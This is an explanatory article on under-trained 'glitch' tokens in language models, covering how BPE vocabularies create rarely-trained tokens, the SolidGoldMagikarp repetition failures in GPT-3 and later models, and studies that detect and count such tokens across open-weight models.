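# Under-trained token embeddings in large language models and why repeating them can derail model output

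## Tokens, embeddings and next-token prediction

Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series process text as a sequence of tokens. A token can be a single byte, a piece of a word, a whole word or a long username, and each has its own learned vectors. Most vocabularies contain some tokens that rarely appeared in the training text, so their vectors are poorly trained. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) asked a GPT-3 model to repeat that string, it output "distribute".

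The two strings have no obvious link in spelling, sound or meaning. Any connection between them would lie in the numbers that the model uses in place of text.

### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

A neural network computes on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with an ID number. Most current tokenizers get their list of tokens, the vocabulary, from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted BPE to text so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words absent from its training data. BPE starts with single characters as its units. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit wherever it occurs, adds that unit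 to the vocabulary, and repeats. The developer chooses the number of merges.

Their paper includes a short program with a toy corpus: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A marker (·) closes each word, so "newest" begins as n e w e s t ·. The pair e + s occurs once in every "newest" and every "widest", nine times in all. Two other pairs, s + t and t + ·, tie with it, and the program takes the one it counted first. Run by hand, the first four merges go like this:

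| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New unit | "newest" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | n e w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | n e w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | n e w est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | n e w est· |

A fifth merge joins lo and w into low. The word "lowest" does not appear in the corpus. The tokenizer splits it into characters, applies the five merges in the order it learned them, and produces low + est·. Both units come from other words, which is why the method is useful for rare vocabulary.

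BPE never removes a unit from its vocabulary. In the toy corpus, the second merge makes every "es" part of "est", but "es" keeps its entry and its ID. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this in their own data, where "safeguar" stayed in the vocabulary although every occurrence had been merged into "safeguard". Such leftovers are one source of tokens that rarely appear in training text. Another is a mismatch between the text used to train the tokenizer and the text used to train the model.

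*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes GPT-2, which was trained on millions of web pages. GPT-2 has a BPE vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and GPT-3 uses the same one. The BPE merges start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so any input can be encoded.

### Leading spaces and alternative splits

GPT-style tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself instead of using the end-of-word marker. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, ran "Hello world!" through the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and got three IDs: 9906, 1917 and 0. ID 1917 stands for " world" with its space, and the tokenizer encodes "world" without the space differently. In the older vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, the software developer Simon Willison found " David" at 3271, "David" at 11006 and the odd username fragment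 " davidjl" at 23282. Capitalization also changes the ID, which OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* illustrates with 2266 for " red" and 2296 for " Red". OpenAI also points out that the IDs depend on the encoding. They are arbitrary labels, so 3271 and 11006 don't indicate that the two strings share five letters.

The leading space is therefore part of the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which has ID 43453. The vocabulary has no token for the same letters without the space, so if a prompt omits it, the model receives a sequence of shorter tokens instead. The shorter string "GoldMagikarp" has its own token, with ID 42202.

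A string can also be split into tokens in several ways. In the toy vocabulary, low + est· produces "lowest", but so does lo + w + est·, and so do the seven single units. The tokenizer applies its merges by fixed priority until none applies, so it always gives the same result for the same text and never outputs the longer versions. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls that result the canonical tokenization and the alternatives equivalent tokenizations. They all decode to the same bytes, but the model receives different IDs and may well respond differently. In one of the paper's examples, the single token "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, led a model to describe a game about building forts. When the model was instead given sub-tokens, shorter vocabulary entries that together spell the same string, it described the library.

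### From an ID to a probability

When a prompt contains token 43453, the model uses that ID to look up a row in a table with one row per token. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, a fast.ai tutorial, describes these rows as trainable parameters.

The row is the token's input embedding. The 2025 tutorial stresses that the transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, receives the token as this vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model, each row has 768 numbers, so the table's 50,257 rows hold about 38.6 million. The model doesn't receive the token's spelling, so it must have learned whatever it can do with the token's letters from text.

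The prompt's token vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to each position's vector a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones, and a small network transforms the result. The stack's output at the last position is the final hidden vector, h. The prompt can affect the prediction of the next token only through h, so when the user asks the model to repeat a token, h must encode which token to repeat.

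To turn h into a prediction the model uses a second set of vectors. Each token i in the vocabulary has an output embedding u_i, as long as h, and the model takes the dot product of the two: it multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit, its raw score as a possible next token:

z_i = u_i · h

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

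p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with output embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and h is (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and −1, and the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A component shared by all output embeddings therefore has no effect on the predictions, since it adds the same amount to every logit. Land and Bartolo (2024) rely on this property in *Fishing for Magikarp*, a search for under-trained tokens in two dozen open-weight models.

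The software then picks a token, either at random according to the probabilities or, at a setting called temperature zero, by taking the one with the highest logit. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. Rumbelow and Watkins ran their GPT-3 tests at temperature zero, so a wrong word in those answers means that another token had a higher logit than the right one. A correct repetition depends on two of the token's vectors. The layers must build a suitable h from its input embedding, and its output embedding must score higher against that h than those of more than fifty thousand other tokens.

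In some models these two vectors are the same. Models with tied embeddings use one matrix for both, while untied models learn two. Of the 24 models that Land and Bartolo list, six have tied embeddings, including two sizes of GPT-2 and Google's Gemma models. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on the list are untied, and so is GPT-J, an independent open model that reuses GPT-2's tokenizer. GPT-J also adds a learned constant, called a bias, to each logit. Although GPT-2's embeddings are tied, it applies a rescaling step with its own learned weights just before the final dot product, so the effective output embedding is not an exact copy of the input embedding.

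In a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda wrote that he believed OpenAI's GPT-3 to be untied, and warned that patterns in GPT-2's embeddings might therefore not carry over to it. The warning is a good one because a tied vector has to both represent a token as input and help predict it as output. It also matters because the most famous wrong answers come from GPT-3, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

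### What training adjusts

Both kinds of embedding start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts each next token in existing text, and the cross-entropy loss is −log p for the token that actually came next. In the three-token example, the loss is 0.35 if the first token follows and 3.35 if the third does. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and a gradient step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks weights by a small fraction at each step regardless of the text.

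Embeddings are learned during training, like the model's other weights. The model can learn a token's input embedding only from text that contains the token.

### Under-trained, untrained and glitch tokens

An under-trained token is one that appeared too rarely in the training text for the model to learn its embeddings well. Land and Bartolo call a token "untrained" only when they have a clear indication that it never appeared there. A "glitch token" is defined by the model's behaviour rather than by the token's training history. The model does something abnormal with it in a stated test, often a repetition test, which is a prompt that asks the model to reproduce the token exactly. Many writers use these terms interchangeably, which does little harm for the most notorious tokens.

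However, a token can fail Land and Bartolo's repetition tests even though it occurred in training. Jamba, a model from AI21, has a special marker for the start of a text. Its embeddings clearly show that the marker occurred in training, yet the highest probability the model gave it in the tests was about one in a hundred million. The likely reason is harmless. The marker appears only at the start of an input, so the model never had to predict it during training. Conversely, some tokens cause errors but are not confirmed as under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirm a token only if its probability stays below 1% across prompts that repeat it many times, and they acknowledge that this strict test misses some tokens that cause errors.

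Whether a token is under-trained depends partly on the model. "Fishing for Magikarp" confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three models use the GPT-2 tokenizer. The paper suggests that the training data of the two later models may have differed more from the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer.

Counts of glitch tokens vary even more with the choice of test. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 of the 2,540 tokens they tested. Tang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later release, to repeat each of its 128,256 vocabulary entries, spell it and count its characters. The model could not repeat 11,733 tokens. The count rose to 16,579 when spelling failures were included, and to 22,026 when character-counting failures were also included.

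The last figure does not show that 22,026 tokens are under-trained, because counting characters is hard for a model that receives no characters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so the failures depend largely on the token. That is a reasonable point, but the repetition failures alone outnumber Land and Bartolo's confirmed tokens by about twenty to one. Part of that gap must come from testing the whole vocabulary, and part probably comes from the scoring, which requires an exact byte match. An answer that only loses its leading space therefore fails. When Rumbelow and Watkins gave ChatGPT the fragment "bsite", it returned "website", which would also fail an exact repetition test but is a much milder error than "distribute".

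## How GPT models answered when asked to repeat or define certain tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across the odd tokens in January 2023 while building a tool at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The tool searches for the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen output. The idea came from work on image classifiers, where a researcher can adjust a random picture step by step until the classifier's score for "goldfish" is as high as possible. Text is harder to adjust this way because there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so their tool adjusted embeddings, which can change by small amounts, and kept them close to the embeddings of real tokens.

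The method depends on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To examine this, the two researchers ran k-means clustering on the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups, each with a centre that is the average of its members. They then looked up the token nearest to each centre, expecting it to fit the group's theme. Instead, the same few strings kept coming up across runs, among them " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most of these strings did not belong to the group whose centre they were nearest to.

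Web searches turned up nothing substantial about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT. A later first-person account, *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, reports that ChatGPT insisted " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the word "distribute".

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) switched their experiments from ChatGPT to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, because ChatGPT had no temperature setting and was changing daily. Their follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, lists the twelve prompts they used. One is "Please repeat back the string 'X' to me", and the others vary the word order and the quotation marks. The researchers also tested every token in the vocabulary with a prompt of this type, then retested the few thousand suspects on ChatGPT. That left 374 problem tokens out of 50,257. They classed 241 as "merely confused", including the word fragment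 "bsite", and about 133 as "truly weird".

### The kinds of wrong answer

The answers in this table all come from davinci-instruct-beta at temperature zero.

| Kind of answer | Token in the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A different word | " SolidGoldMagikarp" | "distribute" |
| A claim not to hear | Various | "I'm sorry, I didn't hear you" |
| An invented definition | " externalTo" | "SpaceEngineers" means "to make a sound like a frog" |
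| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
| Other letters, spelled out | " TheNitromeFan" | R, O, L, B, E, R, Y |
| An insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Different answers to one prompt | " guiActiveUn" | "You are not a robot." or "You are a banana." |

The rows overlap. The frog definition, for instance, is attached to a glitch token that the prompt never mentioned. Some replacement words also resemble part of the original token. For "InstoreAndOnline" the model gave "Institute" and "Instruction", and for " Skydragon" it gave "Dragons" among other words. In the published examples, its spelling of " strutConnector" always began C-A-T. These answers, unlike "distribute", show that the model had some information about the token.

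The most common replacement by far was " newcom", presumably a piece of "newcomer". Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that it appeared in about 15% of their many thousands of completions. The model could repeat " newcom" without difficulty. "Slaught", "senal" and "volunte" also recurred, though much less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of the " newcom" pattern, so it must depend on something particular to GPT-3.

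The insults are the best-known answers but probably the least informative. "You're a jerk" was not a stable response to "StreamerBot". Running the prompt again often gave an evasion such as "I don't know what you're talking about", even though the same prompt should always give the same answer at temperature zero. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had nearly equal logits, so tiny rounding errors could change which one ranked first. They had also heard from people familiar with GPT that such errors were a known but rare problem, so a varying answer alone doesn't identify a glitch token. By contrast, " Dragonbound" produced the single word "Deity" under all twelve wordings of the prompt.

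### Asking what a token means

Asking what a token is produced failures that asking the model to repeat it could not. One reader of the first post asked ChatGPT "What is 龍喚士?", using a three-character token from the list. ChatGPT replied that it needed more context. When the reader told it to repeat the original question, it returned "What is?". If ChatGPT had read the question that way, its request for context was reasonable. Some of the "I didn't hear you" answers may have a similar explanation, although a single exchange is not enough to establish that.

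In other cases the model replaced the subject with a different one. In the comments on the second post, Watkins described asking a GPT-3 model "Who is Leilan?" Leilan was another name on the list of odd tokens. One completion was an interview with the creator of a character called Leilan. When he continued the interview with questions about " petertodd", the answers were still about Leilan. When he finally asked whether Leilan and petertodd were the same character, one answer was that "Leilan and Leilan are two separate characters".

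" petertodd", the online name of a Bitcoin developer, became the second most famous of these tokens. Ordinary repetition prompts led davinci-instruct-beta to spell out phrases such as "N-U-T-M-A-N". A more forceful prompt, ending "back to me immediately!", produced "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!", also spelled out letter by letter. This output is easy to overinterpret, and *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, another first-person account, notes that the same prompting strategy produced nothing noteworthy for any other glitch token.

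Another reader gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives, and asked for a sentence in which that something described itself. The output began "I am a powerful being". After another commenter suggested a control, he ran the prompt again without the tokens, and the model wrote "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The grand tone evidently came from the prompt's wording. Anyone drawing conclusions from the many gods and demons in the stories about " petertodd" would first need to run the same check.

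### "Disperse" and "distribute"

Other people were already experimenting with " SolidGoldMagikarp" in a social media thread from 2 February 2023, three days before Rumbelow and Watkins published. One reply in *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023) compares OpenAI's models. Text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse", while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT very reliably answered "distribute". Code-davinci-002, a model for writing code, often gave either word. Instruction-trained models from outside the GPT-3.5 group behaved completely differently. The writer used such answers to work out which base model each instruction-trained model came from.

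That is a sensible use if related models inherit the same poorly trained embedding. But the replacement word was probably less fixed than the thread suggests, because text-davinci-003 answered "disperse" in another user's test. The meaning was more consistent. When a commenter on the second post asked text-davinci-003 for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp", it listed "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide, Spread, Share" and several more. These look like synonyms for "distribute", although that word wasn't in the list. Whatever vector the model was using for this token led to a consistent idea, so the repetition error was more than a random slip in the last step.

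The user who got "disperse" also removed the space before "SolidGoldMagikarp". The tokenizer then split the string into "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", and the model answered "solid sectarian". It handled the ordinary token correctly and replaced only "GoldMagikarp", which is itself a glitch token.

ChatGPT's answers also changed over time. When Rumbelow and Watkins first tested it, ChatGPT responded to " Smartstocks" with "Followers". A couple of weeks later it answered "406", and by the time they wrote their post it stopped after the opening quotation mark, which was its usual response to the odd tokens.

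### How often the tokens fail

The examples so far are a selection of the strangest answers, so they say little about how often a model fails. The follow-up post has better evidence. GPT-2 and GPT-J had no training in following instructions and almost never succeeded when asked to repeat an anomalous token. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore showed them three completed examples and left the fourth for the model to finish:

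- 'Turntable' > 'Turntable'
- ' expectation' > ' expectation'
- '215' > '215'
- 'EStreamFrame' >

They ran this prompt for 85 anomalous tokens and, for comparison, 100 randomly chosen English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Anomalous tokens repeated | English words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 of 85 (21%) | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
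| GPT2-xl | 43 of 85 (51%) | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 (20%) | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

In the baseline tests, the models completed the format for most ordinary words, so the format itself did not cause the failures. GPT-J also copied all 100 nonsense strings, which are at least as unfamiliar as "EStreamFrame", so unfamiliarity alone does not cause the failure either. A tokenizer normally breaks a nonsense string into shorter, common tokens that a model can copy one at a time, but it encodes "EStreamFrame" as a single token.

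GPT2-small is a weaker case because it also failed on 18 of the 100 English words. At that rate, it would have missed about 15 of the 85 anomalous tokens, but it missed 67.

The baselines do not isolate rarity in training as the cause, because many of the anomalous tokens are also long run-together names from computer code. A closer comparison would use single tokens of similar length and form that appeared often in the training data. The results also don't show that larger models are less prone to this failure. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and GPT2-xl has 1.5 billion, yet GPT-J repeated far fewer of the tokens. This fits Land and Bartolo's later tests, in which 200 tokens in GPT-J and 67 in GPT2-xl met their definition of under-trained. Differences in training data can't fully explain the variation between models, though, since the two GPT-2 models were trained on the same collection of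 web pages and had repetition rates of 21% and 51%.

### GPT-4 and later models

OpenAI patched ChatGPT on 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, but the problem came back with later models. In June, Willison (2023) noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string “ davidjl”* that GPT-4 treated " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". These answers keep some of the right letters, so GPT-4 had at least partial information about the spelling. However, the token ID Willison gives comes from the GPT-2 vocabulary. GPT-4 used a newer vocabulary called cl100k, so the ID does not show what GPT-4 received.

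The new vocabulary, cl100k, also had problem tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared it with several open-weight models, which Land and Bartolo used to identify likely candidates, including " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative". They then asked OpenAI's models to reformat a list in Python code and copy every entry exactly. All the models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the tokens. Some outputs became repetitive, and in others the model wrote a wrong string and afterwards could not tell it apart from the original. The second failure is more worrying in practice because asking the model to check its copy would not reveal the mistake.

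OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and the affected tokens changed too. Land and Bartolo found a single character that appeared to make GPT-4o end its text, as well as failures on phrases apparently taken from Chinese advertisements. One, " 天天中彩票APP", advertises an app for winning the lottery every day. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for its open-weight models, GPT-4o and the later o4-mini share this vocabulary, called o200k. A new model that reuses a vocabulary can therefore have the same doubtful tokens, although its training may affect them differently.

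GPT-5 also fails on some tokens. When asked in 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The answer was in the wrong language and script but had nearly the right meaning, which suggests the model had learned something about the token. There seem to be no published repetition tests of the GPT-6 models yet.

More recently, GPT models have produced strange strings that nobody asked for. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, traces the reports to January 2026, when developers saw Chinese gambling advertisements in GPT-5.3's output during long coding sessions. In February GPT-5.2 produced similar text when it should have called a software tool, and from August the strings appeared in the automatically generated titles of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the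 problem on 25 July and said they expected a future model update to fix it. The strings resemble the lottery phrases that GPT-4o failed to copy. 爱范儿 suspects a connection with the vocabulary but calls this a preliminary judgement, and the resemblance alone does not establish a cause.

Some newer reports are even weaker evidence. AndroidInsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* covers a user who said ChatGPT produced three screens of nonsense when she asked it to translate a sentence containing a Russian medical term. The outlet's writer tried the same word and got a normal translation. Without the model version and the exact tokens, nobody can tell whether a glitch token caused this.

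The same difficulty now affects the classic examples. The February patch ended the ChatGPT answers from early 2023, and OpenAI has since retired davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the "distribute", "You're a jerk" or " petertodd" outputs on the original models. OpenAI restricted access to its Codex models, including code-davinci-002, even earlier. In March 2023 Willison reported that the company was closing their public interface with three days' notice. Typing " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a current ChatGPT model does not repeat the original test, because the newer vocabularies split the name into several ordinary tokens. Anyone can still repeat the 85-token experiment, because the weights of GPT-2 and GPT-J are public.

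## Tracing how a string gets its own token and then hardly appears in training

Strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" enter a vocabulary automatically. A developer runs byte-pair encoding (BPE) on one body of text, fixes the vocabulary, and then trains the model on another, which is usually larger and may have been filtered more. A string must be frequent in the tokenizer's corpus to get a token, and that token must also be frequent in the model's corpus for the model to learn a good embedding for it. BPE cannot check the token's frequency in the model's corpus because it finishes before the model's training begins.

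A token's ID roughly indicates how frequent the string was in the tokenizer's corpus. GPT-2's vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes, and each merge then takes the next number, so " SolidGoldMagikarp", with ID 43453, came from the 43,198th of 50,000 merges. Earlier merges had higher counts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this order to estimate frequencies in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They start from Zipf's law, under which the 1,000th most common word is about twice as frequent as the 2,000th, and fit a similar curve to tokenizers that they trained on public text. The tokens scatter around the curve, so an ID gives only a range of likely frequencies.

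### Text that was frequent only in the tokenizer's corpus

The usernames come from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. Willison suggests that " davidjl" refers to davidjl123, who led an old ranking of the forum's members with 163,477 posts. If the tokenizer's corpus included the names above the posts, each of his posts added another copy of his name. The digits are missing from the token because GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits before it looks for merges. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan and Smartstocks were also prolific counters.

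People who searched the web for the other strings found many of them in text that software generates. "ForgeModLoader" and "MpServer" appear in logs from modified versions of the game Minecraft, and "srfN" appears in a saved game from Kerbal Space Program. "quickShipAvailable", "inventoryQuantity" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" appear in the page code of online shops. " Leilan" and " Dragonbound" belong to a Japanese mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons. サーティワン ("thirty-one") probably belongs to it too, and appeared in a promotional level for the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

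These searches show where the strings occur, but not how often they occurred in either of OpenAI's unpublished corpora. The nearest substitute is OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. *Glitch token catalog* reports how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contain each GPT-2 token. The rarest tokens overlap heavily with the known glitch tokens, as the mismatch explanation predicts.

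*A new class of glitch tokens* suggests, though, that OpenAI probably didn't exclude most of these strings from the training data. One example is a token made of "ÃÂ" repeated to a length of 64 characters, which is typical of text that software has decoded wrongly several times. It occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, always in pages from archive.org, and one page contains 200,000 characters of it. A model trained on this text would encounter the token often but learn very little about using it elsewhere.

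Token origins are best documented for StarCoder2, a family of code models whose developers published the tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document that illustrates the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating filler text without spaces. A document of encoded data produced "BjKPZFq", and a list of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch". BPE counts occurrences, not documents, so a string that appears 1,000 times in one file is as likely to get a token as one that appears once in each of 1,000 files. When the model is trained on a much larger corpus, that one file is a tiny share of the text, so the token rarely appears.

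### Fragments left behind by later merges

A token that is a fragment of a longer one can be rare even if the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. The GPT-2 vocabulary has " TheNitrome" at ID 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" at 42090. Suppose, with invented numbers, that " TheNitrome" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus when BPE creates it, and that "Fan" follows it 990 times. The next merge joins " TheNitrome" and "Fan", which leaves the shorter token only in the 10 places where something else follows it.

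The real proportions were probably even more lopsided. If another pair's count had fallen clearly between the counts of the two merges, that pair would have taken an ID between theirs. Under Zipf's law, neighbouring merges at this point in the vocabulary differ in frequency by only about one part in 42,000, so nearly every " TheNitrome" must have been part of the full username.

The gap is wider between "GoldMagikarp" at 42202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" at 43453. The same rule suggests that about 3% of the occurrences of "GoldMagikarp" were outside the longer token. These could easily come from links such as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", where no space precedes the name. BPE counts pairs across the whole corpus before each merge, so the order of the posts makes no difference, although *A new class of glitch tokens* suggests that the gap arose because the tokenizer processed more of this user's posts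 later on.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measured how common such leftovers are. For each token they calculated

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

where F₁ is the number of times the token occurs on its own in the finished tokenization and F₂ is the number of times it has disappeared into longer tokens. In the invented example, R is 10 / 1,000, or 0.01. A low ratio isn't enough to identify a fragment, because useful units such as "re" and "import" have low ratios too. The researchers therefore also required the tokens on at least one side to be predictable. Very few endings can follow " includ", for example, while "re" can begin hundreds of words.

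With these criteria, they classed 10,337 (8.02%) of the 128,856 Latin-script tokens in o200k, GPT-4o's vocabulary, as leftovers. The share in the five other tokenizers they examined ranged from about 4% to 10%. They found similar cases in Chinese. Qwen's tokenizer has an entry for the first three characters of the idiom 莫名其妙 ("baffling"), which mean nothing without the fourth, and the entry's ID is one below the full idiom's.

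Sun and colleagues describe these leftovers as under-trained, but their ratio doesn't establish that. It only compares a token with the longer tokens that contain it, and in a corpus of 171 billion tokens, even a small fraction of the occurrences of "include" and "including" could be plenty of training examples. Land and Bartolo tested tokens directly and confirmed severe under-training in a much smaller share, roughly 0.1% to 1% of a typical vocabulary.

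Some fragments really are rare, however. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports only 13 examples of " practition" in OpenWebText, mostly misspellings, words broken across lines and forms of "practitioning". One is " practitionerr", which the tokenizer splits into " practition" + "err" because the merge that creates "err" comes before the one that creates " practitioner". A typing error can therefore give the model a token that hardly appeared in its training data.

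### Reused vocabularies and the mismatch explanation

Developers often reuse an existing tokenizer to train a new model on their own text. This gives a natural test of the mismatch explanation, because the vocabulary stays fixed while the training corpus changes. The counts below come from Land and Bartolo, who tested the roughly 2% of each vocabulary that looked most suspicious in the model's weights.

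| Model | Vocabulary | Was the model trained on the tokenizer's corpus? | Confirmed / tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Unpublished | 67 / 999 | 6.7% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | No, reused | 103 / 999 | 10.3% |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | No, reused | 200 / 999 | 20.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | Yes | 10 / 993 | 1.0% |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | Yes | 14 / 993 | 1.4% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | No, reused | 178 / 993 | 17.9% |

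The developers of GPT-NeoX trained both its tokenizer and the model on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the model has very few confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same vocabulary but was trained on a different corpus, and it has almost 18 times as many. GPT-J and Pythia are a better comparison because they are close in size and were both trained on the Pile. They differ mainly in vocabulary. GPT-J uses OpenAI's older one and has 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 14 for Pythia.

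For GPT-NeoX and Pythia, Land and Bartolo list "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", which are evidently pieces of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". One would expect fragments like these when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same corpus, since that removes tokens caused by a mismatch between corpora but not fragments of longer words.

The counts reflect more than mismatch. Google's Gemma models share a vocabulary, but the 2-billion-parameter model has 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model has 800. Reusing a vocabulary also does more harm in some models than in others. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, which uses an extended version of GPT-4's cl100k vocabulary, failed on 2,450 of 2,966 tested tokens. StableLM2, which uses a slightly modified version, failed on 138 of 1,997. Some of Qwen's failures come from tokens added to cl100k, including archaic Chinese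 characters and Korean syllables that are valid but never occur in normal writing.

The comparison also suggests that GPT-2's training text probably included " SolidGoldMagikarp", contrary to the popular account that OpenAI built its tokenizer on text that included r/counting and removed that text before training GPT-2. If the name had been missing, Land and Bartolo should have confirmed the token as under-trained in GPT-2, as they did in GPT-J and Phi-2. Their test is strict, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 learned the token well. The answer "distribute" came from GPT-3, which had a different training corpus, so a mismatch between tokenizer and training text could easily have arisen with that model, although nobody outside OpenAI can check.

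### Unreachable tokens and missing characters

Other tokens are rare because of a configuration or preprocessing error, even if their text is common. A token is unreachable if the tokenizer never produces it from text. To find these tokens, Land and Bartolo converted each ID to its string, tokenized the string again and checked whether the same ID came back. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this check. Someone had added them to the vocabulary by hand, but the tokenizer encoded the emojis in other ways. The models' weights clearly show that the tokens never occurred in training.

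Some unreachable tokens have still been trained. OLMo's vocabulary has over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks that are unreachable because tokens for multiple spaces take precedence. Many of them occurred in training, partly because a software update changed the tokenizer's behaviour.

Preprocessing can also remove characters from the training text. Windows ends a line with a carriage return followed by a line feed, while most other systems use only the line feed. If a developer converts every line ending to a line feed, the model never learns the carriage return, but a user can still paste one into a prompt. In GPT-2, the carriage return, the tab and every other ASCII control character except the line feed appear untrained, and Land and Bartolo suspect a preprocessing mismatch. *Glitch token catalog* also lists control characters among the rarest tokens in OpenWebText. In the Mistral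 models, most of the under-trained tokens are strings of punctuation that end in a carriage return.

Errors can also create tokens that should not exist. The Yi 9B vocabulary contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because "\n", the code for a line break, lost its backslash in the tokenizer's corpus. A few rare tokens do not come from errors. Thirteen of the 256 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, so a vocabulary that includes every byte has thirteen tokens that never appear in correctly encoded text.

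### Chinese advertising phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

GPT-4o's vocabulary has more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters. An expert panel assembled by Zhang and colleagues classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 gambling phrases and 219 pornographic ones. The other 95 include "watch online" and "free video", which are common on spam sites but harmless in themselves, so the 46.6% figure depends on a broad definition of pollution. Counting only gambling and pornography would lower it to about 41%.

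The panel found no polluted tokens in the GPT-4 vocabulary, but this is weak evidence that its corpus was clean, because the vocabulary has so few long Chinese tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary, which extends GPT-4's, has only about a hundred. GPT-4o repeated 54.2% of the polluted phrases correctly, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, which has to read the same phrases as shorter tokens, repeated 100% of them correctly, which suggests that the phrases themselves are not the problem.

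A Chinese news page in mC4, a public multilingual web corpus, shows how such phrases can become frequent enough to get tokens. Most of its content is normal, but spam at the top and bottom repeats the name of a lottery game, 大发快三, 67 times. Zhang and colleagues estimate that pages related to an adult-film actress make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, based on the ID of the token for her name. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, her name received ID 181,497, close to its ID of 185,946 in OpenAI's vocabulary.

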